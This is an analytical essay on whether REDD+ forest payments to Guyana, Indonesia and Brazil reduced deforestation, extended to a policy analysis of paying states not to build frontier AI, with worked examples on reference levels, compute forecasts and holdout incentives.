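Before joining the Facility, a government must show that it can manage public money properly and has, or plans to set up, a complaints procedure. It must also define how the money will reach communities with their consent, and set up digital tools to track it, according to the United Nations (2025). Devex's *Brazil's forest finance plan takes shape ahead of COP30* reports that the Facility can suspend payments to a government that doesn't set up communities' access to the money according to the rules.

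A transfer to a committee's account is easy to verify, but it is much harder to check whether the committee represents remote villages or whether they agreed to how it spends the money. Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) reports that the share need not be cash. A government could then count a clinic it would have built anyway, and the money would replace its own spending, as grants may have done at Ibama. Fern's *What is the Tropical Forests Forever Facility (TFFF)* argues that the money should go straight to communities. The agency route comes close to that, but the government decides whether to use it.

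Critics quoted by the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, say the communities that protect the forest get too small a share. Of a $4 payment per hectare, national governments keep $3.20 and communities get 80 cents. A $50 billion fund could pay $1.35 per hectare, of which communities would get 27 cents.

Communities would also lose money when others cleared forest. In a country with 10 million hectares of forest and no clearing, communities would get at least $8 million a year. If ranchers cleared 0.4% of the forest, the country's payment would halve and the communities' minimum would fall to $4 million, even if the communities had cleared nothing themselves. The government could make up the difference from its 80% share, but the rule doesn't require it.

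### How much arrives, and when

Indigenous peoples and local communities have historically received less than 1% of international climate finance, according to CIF (2025), a group of multilateral climate funds with a grant programme for them. At the 2021 climate conference, donors pledged $1.7 billion for these communities' land rights. Mongabay's *Norway pledges more direct funding to support Indigenous peoples in Brazil* (2025) reports that donors delivered $521 million in 2023, but only $55 million, or 10.6%, went directly to the communities. By 2025 donors had delivered $2.35 billion, more than they had pledged, but direct access to the money still lagged, according to Eco-Business' *Global forest rights funding grows, but direct access lags*.

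These figures cover much more than payments for results, and money that goes through an NGO or a ministry can still benefit a village. Even so, they suggest that Guyana's 20% is unusually high.

The World Bank's Carbon Fund has each country draw up a benefit-sharing plan setting out who will receive money or services and on what terms. But a country can't share money it hasn't received. In December 2025, the Bank paid most of what it owed for East Kalimantan's 2019–20 result, so a village there might have waited more than five years for most of its share. Guyana's villages also waited more than five years for their share of the credits for 2016.

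Delays at the Amazon Fund continued after the money reached Brazil. By 2017 federal agencies had received only 47% of what BNDES had committed to them. NGOs, universities and municipalities were better at carrying out their projects.

### Protectors and clearers

Suppose a government has $10 million a year to share between ranchers and villages. Without payments, the ranchers would clear 5,000 of their 100,000 hectares of forest this year, and the villages would lose 900 of their 900,000. If the government pays the same for every standing hectare, the villages get $9 million and the ranchers $1 million. If it pays for each hectare of clearing avoided, and all the clearing stops, the ranchers get about $8.5 million and the villages $1.5 million.

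The case for paying the ranchers is that they control most of the clearing. At $10 a hectare, hardly any of them would give up a new pasture, so the villages would get most of the money and most of the clearing would go ahead. But paying for avoided clearing rewards people for having threatened the forest, and the next rancher may start clearing to qualify. It also seems unfair to villages that kept their forest without being paid.

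Villages can answer that their forest still stands because they protect it, as Laura George of the Amerindian Peoples Association argues of Guyana's indigenous villagers in Global Voices' *Money from trees* (2024). If miners would move in once villagers stopped patrolling, paying for the patrols prevents clearing just as paying a rancher not to clear does. Without the money, that would happen in some villages but not others. The argument is most convincing where outsiders are already at the boundary, but there a secure land title may help more than cash because it gives the village a legal right to keep them out.

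The state can avoid much of this conflict by policing illegal clearing instead of paying people to stop, and spending the money on those who protect the forest. The Amazon Fund's commitments to 2017 roughly followed this division, with $327 million for monitoring and control and $202 million for sustainable production, mostly through NGOs. But the police can't stop Brazilian farmers from clearing the fifth of their Amazon land that the law allows. These farmers lose income if they leave that forest standing, so they have a reasonable claim to compensation even though they have protected nothing yet.

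## Whether the payments reduced deforestation

The payer wants to know whether the money left more forest standing than there would have been without it. For this, the offer has to change what the government does, and the government's action has to reduce how much forest people clear. Researchers have fairly good evidence on the second step, for example that satellite alerts reduced clearing in Brazil. They know much less about the first, because a government might have adopted the same policy without the money.

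### Guyana and a country that doesn't exist

Guyana's payments covered the whole country, so no unpaid part of it could serve as a comparison. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) therefore compares Guyana with a synthetic control, a stand-in for Guyana without payments made by combining several countries with a lot of forest and little clearing, including Suriname and Gabon. West and his co-authors later applied the same method to single projects. The study uses satellite data on tree cover from 2000 to 2017, along with figures on mining profits, farming and population.

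From 2010 to 2015, Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than its synthetic counterpart, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Norway's formula implied a much larger reduction, crediting Guyana with 14.8 million tonnes in the first year alone, before deductions. If the study is right, Norway's pledge of $250 million comes to about $20 per tonne avoided, rather than $5.

With only one country to study, the usual tests of statistical significance don't work. Researchers can instead pretend that each comparison country received the payments and see how often they find an equally large "effect". But few countries resemble Guyana closely enough to use as comparisons. With nine of them, for example, Guyana would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest effect even if the payments had no effect.

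Suriname is an awkward choice for the comparison because it borders Guyana. If restrictions in Guyana sent gold miners across the border, forest loss in Suriname would have risen, which would have raised forest loss in synthetic Guyana and made the payments look more effective than they were. In Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019), Roopsind said the researchers had found no satisfactory way to measure this leakage. Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, admired the method but said that miners have learned to extract more gold from less land, so predictions based on mining profits may overstate clearing.

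Laing also asked how the payments could have worked, since little of the money was spent in Guyana while Norway was paying. The hydroelectric dam meant to receive much of it never went ahead. The government may have restrained miners because it feared losing the next payment, which shrank quickly once clearing passed 0.056%. But Andrew Hook of the University of Sussex, whose fieldwork is described in REDD-Monitor's *REDD in Guyana* (2019), concluded that a small political elite shaped the policy to suit its own aims.

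After the payments ended in 2015, Guyana's tree cover loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it exceeded synthetic Guyana's. Roopsind suspected that this was partly because the payments had stopped. The Guyana Forestry Commission replied that it found no such rise in its own, sharper images, and that the Maryland data also includes trees killed by storms and drought. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to the region, had damaged forests across South America around 2016. By 2018, losses in the Maryland data were back at their earlier level, although Norway had not resumed annual payments. This fits a temporary natural cause better than a lasting loss of incentive.

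### Indonesia's moratorium

Indonesia's moratorium on new concessions is easier to evaluate because it covered some forests and left out others. It was also part of the agreement with Norway from the start, which makes a link between the offer and the policy more plausible. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, divided the country into squares of 144 hectares and followed their forest cover from 2004 to 2018. They worked in three steps:

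- They matched squares inside the moratorium with similar ones outside it, using slope, peat depth, population, earlier forest cover, and distance to roads, cities and existing concessions.
- They compared how much forest the two groups lost after the moratorium began in 2011.
- They subtracted any difference in trend that already existed before 2011.

Suppose squares inside the moratorium lose 5 hectares of forest each and those outside lose 7, a difference of 2. If the squares inside had already lost 1 hectare less than those outside over a similar period before 2011, the moratorium can account for only 1 hectare of that difference.

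The estimate of dryland forest saved by the moratorium by 2018 is 150,089 hectares without the third step and 117,053 with it. Either figure is less than one hectare per square. The avoided emissions come to between 68 and 87 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over seven years. Groom and colleagues found no effect on peatland, where emissions are highest. They also compared clearing on either side of the moratorium's boundaries and found no significant sign that clearing had moved just outside them.

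Groom and colleagues think it more likely that the effect was small because clearing went on largely unchecked than because the moratorium mostly covered land that companies didn't want. Their evidence is that forest cover kept declining on both sides of the boundary. District governments could remove land from the moratorium by reclassifying it, and they often then licensed it to companies.

Even this small saving would have been worth $339 million to $434.5 million at $5 a tonne, far more than the $56.2 million Norway had agreed to pay. But the agreed payment covered only 2017, and Norway compared that year's clearing with the average for 2006–2016. A wet year or a fall in palm oil prices could have produced the same result, so Norway's calculation couldn't show whether it had got good value. In Mongabay's *Study Indonesia's forest clearing moratorium underdelivered but so did donors* (2022),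 the researchers say that the payment had "no proper counterfactual".

Groom and colleagues also contradict Lang's report that the payment rules left out peat. They say the $56.2 million covered avoided peat fires and decomposition, and only $24 million was for other reductions. Norway's announcements support them. At $5 a tonne, the 4.8 million tonnes announced in 2019 would cost $24 million, and the total of 11.2 million tonnes a year later would cost $56 million. If Groom and colleagues are right, more than half of the payment was for peat, where the moratorium had no measurable effect.

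Indonesia's emissions from deforestation fell much faster than the moratorium can explain. According to *Can carbon emissions from tropical deforestation drop by 50% in 5 years?*, they dropped from 362 million tonnes in 2012 to 205 million in 2013, probably because of both prices and policies. Groom and colleagues' estimates imply that the moratorium saved between 6 and 10 million tonnes in 2013, or roughly 5% of that drop. (The two studies measured emissions differently, so this comparison is rough.)

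Norway's offer probably helped to start the moratorium, but Indonesia made it permanent in 2019, three years before it received any payment for results. Arief Wijaya of the World Resources Institute's Indonesian office told Mongabay that protecting forests was the government's own responsibility and that foreign money was "a bonus".

### Brazil's first fall

In Brazil, the order of events is strong evidence about whether the payments reduced deforestation. The table lists INPE's annual deforestation figures beside the main policies and payments. Each year runs from August of the previous calendar year to July, so the Amazon Fund, which Brazil created on 1 August 2008, appears under 2009.

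| Year to July | Forest cleared (km²) | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | Brazil adopts its action plan and launches satellite alerts |
| 2005 | 19,014 | Enforcement tightens |
| 2006 | 14,286 | Traders agree to the soy moratorium |
| 2007 | 11,651 | Brazil proposes payments in Nairobi |
| 2008 | 12,911 | Norway makes its pledge in Bali; Brazil restricts farm credit |
| 2009 | 7,464 | Brazil creates the Amazon Fund |
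| 2010 | 7,000 | Norway sends its first money |
| 2011 | 6,418 | – |
| 2012 | 4,571 | – |

Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 23,201 square kilometres between 2004 and 2012. About 64% of that fall came before the Amazon Fund existed, and 88% before Norway's first transfer in October 2009. Brazil adopted its action plan more than two years before it proposed the payment scheme in Nairobi, which makes it less likely that it acted in the hope of future payments. *Amazon Fund* (Yamahaki, Breviglieri and Vendramini, 2020), a case study from the Brazilian university FGV, quotes Angelsen's remark that the deal could be seen as "a reward for past performance".

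Several other things could have caused the fall. Farm prices and the exchange rate made clearing less profitable for part of the period. Brazil created large new reserves, though low clearing inside a reserve proves little if the land was too remote for ranchers to want. The credit restrictions required borrowers in the Amazon to show land title and compliance with environmental rules. They began in 2008, so they can explain only the later part of the fall, and they had little effect on land-grabbers who didn't borrow from banks.

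The evidence for enforcement is stronger. *DETERing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019) uses variation in cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement. When a municipality has an unusually cloudy year, inspectors receive fewer DETER satellite alerts and visit less often, for reasons unrelated to local politics. The paper finds that monitoring and enforcement reduced clearing and did not simply push it into neighbouring areas. The comparison is valid only if researchers can separate the effect of cloud from that of rain, because wet forest is harder to burn. The study also doesn't show how much of the national fall in deforestation came from policy as a whole.

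### The view from the border

Brazil has no good synthetic counterpart, but it has a long border. Burgess, Costa and Olken (2023), in *National Borders and the Conservation of Nature*, used satellite data in squares 30 metres wide to compare clearing on the two sides of its 12,800-kilometre Amazon frontier. Soil, climate and distance to markets are much the same a short way into Brazil and a short way into Bolivia or Peru, whereas national policy changes at the line. The effect of a change in Brazilian policy is then:

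effect = (Brazil − neighbours, after) − (Brazil − neighbours, before)

Suppose people clear 0.9% of the forest a year on the Brazilian side of the border and 0.3% on the other. If beef prices fall and both rates drop by a third, the Brazilian rate is still three times its neighbours'. If Brazil starts enforcing its laws instead, its rate drops towards 0.3% while theirs stays the same.

The real data looks much more like the second case. Between 2001 and 2005, the clearing rate on the Brazilian side was more than three times the rate across the border. The difference disappeared between 2006 and 2013 and returned in 2014, according to FGV's *National Borders and the Conservation of Nature*. World prices alone can't easily explain this, because they affect both sides.

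The border comparison does not separate the effects of policy from those of exchange rates. Olken (2023), in *Political Economy and Conservation*, describes it as holding profitability constant, but a strong real reduces what Brazilian exporters earn without affecting Bolivian farmers. Ranchers who moved to Bolivia to escape enforcement would also narrow the gap by increasing clearing there. Most clearing in Brazil happens along the southern and eastern edges of the forest, much of it far from the border, so the size of the effect at the border may not hold for the whole Amazon.

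Even so, the dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Norway's money drove Brazilian policy. The gap closed more than two years before Norway signed its agreement. It reopened the same year Norway finished sending nearly all of its original $1 billion.

### The second fall

Clearing fell again, from 11,594 square kilometres in 2022 to 9,064 in 2023, 6,518 in 2024 and 5,796 in 2025. INPE estimates 3,335 for 2026. The obvious explanation is the change of government. Lula took office in January 2023, five months into that year's count, and Ritchie finds that clearing has fallen by about three quarters from its peak under both of his governments. It rose under Bolsonaro in between.

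Two presidents are a small sample, and nobody has yet done a border comparison or a cloud study for these years. Prices or weather may explain some of the fall in deforestation. A shortage of forest can't explain it, because about four fifths of the Brazilian Amazon is still standing.

The money again came late. In 2023, when clearing fell by more than a fifth, the Amazon Fund paid out less than in any of the previous three years. About three fifths of the fall in clearing to 2026 had happened by July 2024, four months before Norway announced its $60 million contribution. The 2.2 billion reais in grants that BNDES approved in 2025, including the helicopters for Ibama, could have affected only the final part of the fall.

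Clearing had already climbed back above 10,000 square kilometres in the year that ended in July 2019, before Norway withheld its contribution that August. The Bolsonaro government had weakened enforcement, which increased clearing, and dissolved the fund's committees, which led Norway to stop paying. The rise in clearing therefore can't be attributed to the end of the payments.

### What the money may have sustained

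Defenders of the Amazon Fund can still argue that the payments helped. *Strengthening the Fight for the Rainforest* (2026), from Norway's aid agency Norad, says that Norwegian money helped reduce deforestation by protecting indigenous peoples, strengthening enforcement and improving monitoring. On this view, the fund made it easier for Brazil to keep deforestation low after 2009 and to act quickly in 2023.

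There is some evidence for this. Yamahaki and colleagues found that 47% of the fund's approved money went to monitoring and control, the kind of policy that the cloud study found effective. In *Fundo Amazônia*, Cardoso (2022) reports that the fund helped more than 746,000 farmers enter their land in a national environmental register, covering over 90 million hectares. Once a property is on the register, inspectors can link a clearing to a named person. The fund also gave states a vote on its steering committee only if they had a plan against deforestation, and an evaluation that Cardoso cites found that this rule encouraged them to write one.

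GIZ, the German aid agency, evaluated the fund's projects on indigenous lands. Germany is also a donor to the fund. Clearing fell below its earlier level in every project between 2014 and 2018, and rose sharply after the projects ended. Clearing across the Amazon was not falling in those years, which makes the drop stronger evidence that the projects helped. But the later rise followed the regional trend, and comparing a project with its own past can't show what would have happened on similar land without a project.

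The institutions were not durable enough to support the defenders' case. In 2013 the government moved control of its anti-deforestation plan from the president's office to the environment ministry, which had less power over the agriculture and mining ministries. Yamahaki and colleagues say that, as a result, the fund's projects became more operational and failed to support reform of the subsidies that encourage clearing. Bolsonaro's government abolished the plan in April 2020. Norway's money, much of which was still in BNDES's accounts, did not prevent either change.

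Norad's evidence from the past year is weak. Norad cites a 41% fall in Brazilian deforestation in 2025, a Global Forest Watch figure that covers the whole country and can change a lot with the number of fires. INPE reports an 11% fall for the Amazon. Neither figure shows what would have happened without Norwegian money.

The effect the defenders claim may be too small to detect. By 2017 donors had given the fund about $1.2 billion. To justify that sum at $1,835 a hectare, the fund had to prevent about 6,500 square kilometres of clearing, or 650 a year over ten years. That is about a tenth of the average clearing in 2011–2015, which was 5,620 square kilometres a year. Clearing can change by more than that from year to year for many other reasons, so a payment could be worth its price even if national figures cannot prove it.

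### The Auditor General's review

*Investigation of Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative* (2018), by Norway's Office of the Auditor General, described the initiative's results as "delayed and uncertain". It covered the first ten years, for which parliament had allocated 23.5 billion kroner. By the end of 2016, Norway had paid 8.3 billion kroner for reduced emissions in Brazil, Guyana and Colombia, with 7.4 billion going to Brazil.

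They observed that clearing in Brazil had more than halved before the partnership began. It kept falling in the first year and then levelled off. They attributed part of the early fall to effective prosecution of illegal logging, and found that Brazil had struggled to move on to reducing legal clearing because ministries disagreed. Large sums lay unused in Brazil and Guyana, and Norway could do little when a partner lost interest.

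The auditors also found a problem with leakage. Norway paid Brazil only for reducing deforestation in the Amazon, but the auditors cited research estimating that emissions from clearing and land use in 2016 were as high in the Cerrado as in the Amazon. A fall in Amazon deforestation alone was therefore weak evidence of a national reduction.

This audit examined how well the government had met parliament's aims, and it contains no estimate of how much forest would have been cleared without the payments. "Uncertain" fairly describes the results, but it doesn't mean they were zero. Ola Elvestuen, the climate minister, accepted the audit's recommendations but disagreed with some of its main conclusions, according to Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment in *OAG reviews the Norwegian International Climate and Forest Initiative* (2018).

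### What is established for each country

The evidence that policy reduced deforestation is strongest in Brazil, but the evidence that the payments caused the policy is weakest there.

| Country | Did clearing fall below what would have happened? | Did the payments cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guyana | Probably, by about a third in 2010–2015, according to one study | Possibly, but nobody has shown how |
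| Indonesia | Slightly on dry land in 2011–2018; no measurable effect on peat | Probably in part, since the moratorium was a condition of the deal |
| Brazil, 2004–2012 | Yes, with policy a major cause | Not the start, and at most a small part of the rest |
| Brazil, 2022–2026 | Very likely, though no comparison study yet covers it | Not the start; the effect of later grants is unknown |

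## Which states would be paid not to build frontier AI, and against what forecast

Some researchers want governments to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that companies are on course to build AI far smarter than people before they know how to control it, and that it could cause human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. If the danger is real, holding back is like preserving a forest, because everyone benefits but the state that does it bears the cost.

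Building frontier AI takes chips, electricity, researchers and capital. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which cost about $31,000 each in 2025. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies the United States and China as the main frontier states as of January 2025. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, and American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with nearly $100 billion in China (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Europe hosts 5% of the world's capacity (Centre for Future Generations, *AI preparedness*).

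### What people have proposed

Several proposals offer states a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint. Dennis and colleagues write that a frontier state could share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and part of the profits, and could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger of weapons. A state that is behind might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and accepting the benefits than by entering a race it would probably lose.

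Offering a state benefits in return for not building frontier AI works only if the state believes the benefits will keep coming. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could withdraw them once the recipient depends on them. Sharing the technology itself could also backfire. If it narrows the recipient's gap with the leader, the recipient may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Paying money partly avoids this problem, although a government could spend the money on chips.

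Other proposals restrict access to chips or trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban large training runs everywhere. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant states could face sanctions. *Article VI*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies on the chip rules of such a treaty, describes the incentive to join as being able to make and own chips without other states acting to stop it, which is closer to lifting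 a threat than to making a payment.

A third group of proposals uses tradable permits. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* suggests capping the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and auctioning permits to developers. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run, and some of the revenue could pay for audits and safety work in poorer countries. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, countries cap their production of computing power and robots, auction permits and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only the computing power used to run finished models, on the grounds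 that capping training would harm research. Because it exempts training, it would not directly restrain frontier development.

No published proposal appears to apply the REDD+ model to AI by forecasting what each state would build and paying it for building less. Christoph's comes closest, but it is modelled on emissions trading, in which a regulator fixes the total and needs no forecast for each participant. The categories of state, forecasts and prices below are therefore illustrations that extend the forest evidence to AI.

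### Builders, possible builders and everyone else

The United States and China resemble Brazil in 2004. They do most of the frontier AI building, so a payer could be fairly confident that a large cut in building was a real change. But Norway was a rich country paying a poorer one, and it cleared no tropical forest itself. With AI, the states that most need restraining also have the most money. If they paid others to abstain while continuing to build, they would mainly be protecting their own lead. Europeans made a similar objection to forest offsets in 2001, that buyers could go on emitting.

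Payments might make the most difference in states that could build frontier AI but have not yet done so. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were trying to build it in early 2025. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and a large state-led effort in South Korea. According to Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals*, the Emirates' deal with OpenAI would supply enough chips "to do basically anything", including training.

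Past building is a poor predictor of what these states will do next, just as Guyana's past deforestation is a poor predictor once a new road or a higher gold price makes remote forest worth clearing. Some of these states can build frontier AI only together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that mid-sized economies cannot catch up alone and proposes a joint project. Suppose five states each hold a quarter of the necessary budget, so any four can go ahead. A separate forecast for each state would predict no frontier systems, giving each a reference level of zero, even though together they would build one. Paying one state to withdraw would not stop the project, so the payer would have to pay two.

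Most other states have no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. Paying them not to build one is like paying to protect forest that nobody can reach. A formula like Norway's for Guyana, which moved the reference level halfway towards an average for developing countries, would credit them with giving up AI programmes they had never planned. Competitive bidding would make this worse. *Paying the Piper* discusses auctions in which owners of oil, gas and coal bid for payments to leave it in the ground. The proposal's supporters expect the owners with the least to lose to bid lowest. In an AI auction, the lowest bidders would be the states that were never going to build.

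There are still reasons to pay such states. They share the risks of AI and receive few of the profits, and a payer may want their help in checking compliance. But payments made for those reasons would be aid, and the payer could not count them as having prevented anyone from building frontier AI.

### Four reference levels for one state

Forest agencies can average past clearing because it usually changes by much less than a factor of two each year. AI capacity can grow much faster. Suppose a state opens 100 megawatts of new AI data centres in 2024, 200 in 2025 and 400 in 2026. In 2027 it agrees to hold new building at 400 megawatts. It has also announced plans for 1,500 megawatts that year, and in the past it has completed 60% of what it announced. At $1 million for each megawatt not built:

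| Basis of the reference level | Level (MW) | Credited reduction (MW) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2024–2026 | 233 | 0 | 0 |
| Continued doubling | 800 | 400 | $400 million |
| Announced plans, less 40% | 900 | 500 | $500 million |
| Announced plans in full | 1,500 | 1,100 | $1.1 billion |

A state paid against its historical average would receive nothing, even if it had really given up half of its growth. The other levels depend on a forecast, and forecasts of AI building change quickly. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend at least $640 billion on capital investments that year. By October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). The increase is at least 60 times what Norway has given the Amazon Fund since 2009.

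Forecasts for individual countries are no more stable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks countries as sites for large data centres and finds that construction speed matters most. A one-year construction delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

Companies may also build less for reasons unrelated to the payment. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion between July and October because suppliers delivered capacity late. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months (PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026)). A payer that had signed a contract in October could reward a government for spending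 cuts that investors had forced on its companies.

American export policy also complicates the forecast. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a US rule, since withdrawn, that was meant to keep a middle tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier by limiting their chips. As long as such a rule is effective, paying those countries prevents little frontier development. If the United States lifts it, their reference levels should rise. The United States would then be a likely payer while also deciding how much the other countries can build. It might reasonably prefer to refuse to sell them chips rather than pay them not to use them.

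### Measuring computing power instead

Data centres also run finished models for customers, so a payer could instead measure training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Regulators and researchers commonly set the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose a state's largest model took 10²⁴. If that figure triples every year, it reaches 8.1 × 10²⁵ after four years, just below the threshold, but if it quadruples every year, it reaches 2.6 × 10²⁶, well above it. A small change in the assumed growth rate can therefore change whether the state is forecast to have a frontier model to give up.

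A state could also collect the full payment every year for keeping its training compute flat while better methods made its models much more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continues and the state keeps up with the best methods, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations in four years' time could produce a model as capable as one that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ today. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as large training runs. REDD+ has the same gap between what the payer measures and what it wants when a thinned forest still counts as forest.

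### Announcing a national programme

Suppose the state in the table announces a national AI programme with another 2,000 megawatts of data centres, and spends $20 million on consultants, site studies and a launch event. If the payer accepts announced plans in full, the yearly payment rises by $2 billion. If it deducts 40%, the payment rises by $1.2 billion. Even if it counts only a twentieth of the new plan, the reference level rises by 100 megawatts and the payment by $100 million, five times what the state spent on the announcement.

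A forecast of what a state would build may have to rest on little evidence. After an American deal with the Emirati company G42, for example, an unnamed US official said the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the Emirates, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Leaving that site out of the reference level for 2029 could deny the Emirates payment for a real sacrifice, but including it would let any government that can get a similar deal announced raise its own payment.

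The payer could insist on costlier evidence, such as chips bought or grid connections under construction. Most governments with no serious plans would then drop out, but the others would have to start building to be paid for not building. If it costs $500,000 to make each planned megawatt credible and the payer offers $1 million a year for it, preparation pays for itself in six months. Forest owners in Harstad's model gain in the same way from building roads that make cutting more profitable. In the AI case, the chips and trained staff would remain if the payments stopped, so the state could build frontier AI sooner than it could have without the scheme.

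A country usually can't raise its REDD+ payments by announcing plans to clear more forest, because the forecast is based on average past deforestation. A payer would have no equally good defence against a state that announces plans to build frontier AI, because the only hard data is about the past, which is little help in predicting what a state that has not yet started would do.

Under a permit scheme, states would argue about how to divide the cap rather than about the forecast. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, predicts that limits on robots would be the hardest part to negotiate. Limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. With a firm cap, however, any excess permits one state won would come out of other states' shares. REDD+ has no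 such constraint on inflated reference levels, because the payer can keep issuing credits.

### A flat payment to every state that abstains

A payer could avoid forecasts by paying the same amount each year to every state that doesn't build frontier AI, and ending payments to any state that builds it. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility would similarly pay countries for standing forest and deduct money for forest that is cleared.

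Suppose 180 states are eligible. Ten of them could build frontier AI, each has a 20% chance of doing so, and each would need $1 billion a year to abstain. On average, the payments would prevent two programmes.

- If the payer can identify the ten, it spends $10 billion a year, or $5 billion for each programme prevented.
- If another 20 states pass themselves off as possible builders, it spends $30 billion, or $15 billion each.
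- If it pays all 180, it spends $180 billion, or $90 billion each.

A flat payment of $100 million would cost only $18 billion, but by assumption none of the ten states would accept it. The payer can take back no more than it gave, so a flat payment has to be large enough to persuade the state most tempted to build.

Paying for avoided building is therefore much cheaper in this example, even with twice as many false claims as true ones. The case for a flat payment is that it gives no state a reason to acquire chips for show. The cheaper scheme could be more dangerous if even a few of the 20 pretenders became able to build and later did.

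A payment proportional to national income might be a reasonable compromise. At 0.1%, an economy of $2 trillion would receive $2 billion and one of $10 billion would receive $10 million. Most of the money would go to states that could afford an AI programme, and a state could not increase its payment by announcing one. But the richest abstainers would receive the most, which would be hard to defend to poor states that also abstained.

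### When one project is enough

Forest damage adds up hectare by hectare. If ten countries with equal emissions would clear their forests and a payer persuades nine to stop, it avoids 90% of the damage. On Scher and colleagues' view of AI, a single project anywhere could cause the catastrophe, so what matters is the chance that at least one state builds. If *n* states remain free to build and each does so independently with probability *p*:

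chance that somebody builds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With ten states and a 20% chance for each:

| States persuaded to stop | Forest damage avoided | Chance that somebody builds AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Persuading the first state lowers the chance that at least one state builds by less than 3 percentage points, and persuading the last lowers it by 20. Each state therefore has a reason to hold out until the others have signed, when its agreement is worth the most. If an eleventh state outside the scheme is certain to build, the chance is 100% in every row, however many states are paid. This is roughly the situation for payments to other states while the United States and China keep building.

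Norway could start with Brazil and get some benefit even if no other country joined, but a program that paid states not to build frontier AI would need nearly every capable state to take part. A voluntary offer is a weak way to persuade the last few, so it makes sense that Scher and colleagues would use sanctions as well as benefits.

The contrast is overstated in some respects, because partial restraint can still delay frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would need a couple of years. Paying other possible builders would then extend the delay that the two leaders had created. One state's restraint may also reduce the pressure on others to race, but the formula treats their decisions as independent. And some harms from AI, such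 as cyberattacks, add up across developers, so fewer developers could mean less damage. A payer concerned mainly with those harms could use a scheme closer to REDD+.

### The cost of stopping the leaders

If the danger comes from whoever builds frontier AI first, the payer needs to sign up the United States and China before any other state, and paying them would cost far more than paying any forest country. At the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range, the four American companies are investing $730 billion in 2026, or $2 billion a day. Norway gave the Amazon Fund $1.32 billion between 2009 and 2025, and those companies invest that much in about 16 hours.

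This comparison overstates what a payer would have to offer. Some of the money goes into warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and a company that doesn't build a data centre keeps what it would have spent. Its opportunity cost is the extra profit it expected. If the four companies expected to earn 12% a year on the $730 billion and could earn 8% elsewhere, they would give up $29 billion a year. Covering that loss would still take 22 times Norway's total every year, and would cover only a single year's investment.

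Nobody can verify the expected profit either. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026. On present cash flow, they would be better off building less. They continue because they expect much larger returns later, and a payer would have to match those expected returns or persuade the companies that their forecast was wrong.

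A government would also give up more than profit. If American leaders believe AI will determine military power, no plausible sum would persuade them to stop while China continued, and Chinese leaders would presumably reason the same way. Each government would want the other to stop in return, so the agreement would resemble arms control more than Norway's contracts with Brazil and Indonesia.

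## Verification, displacement and reversal when the forgone activity is AI

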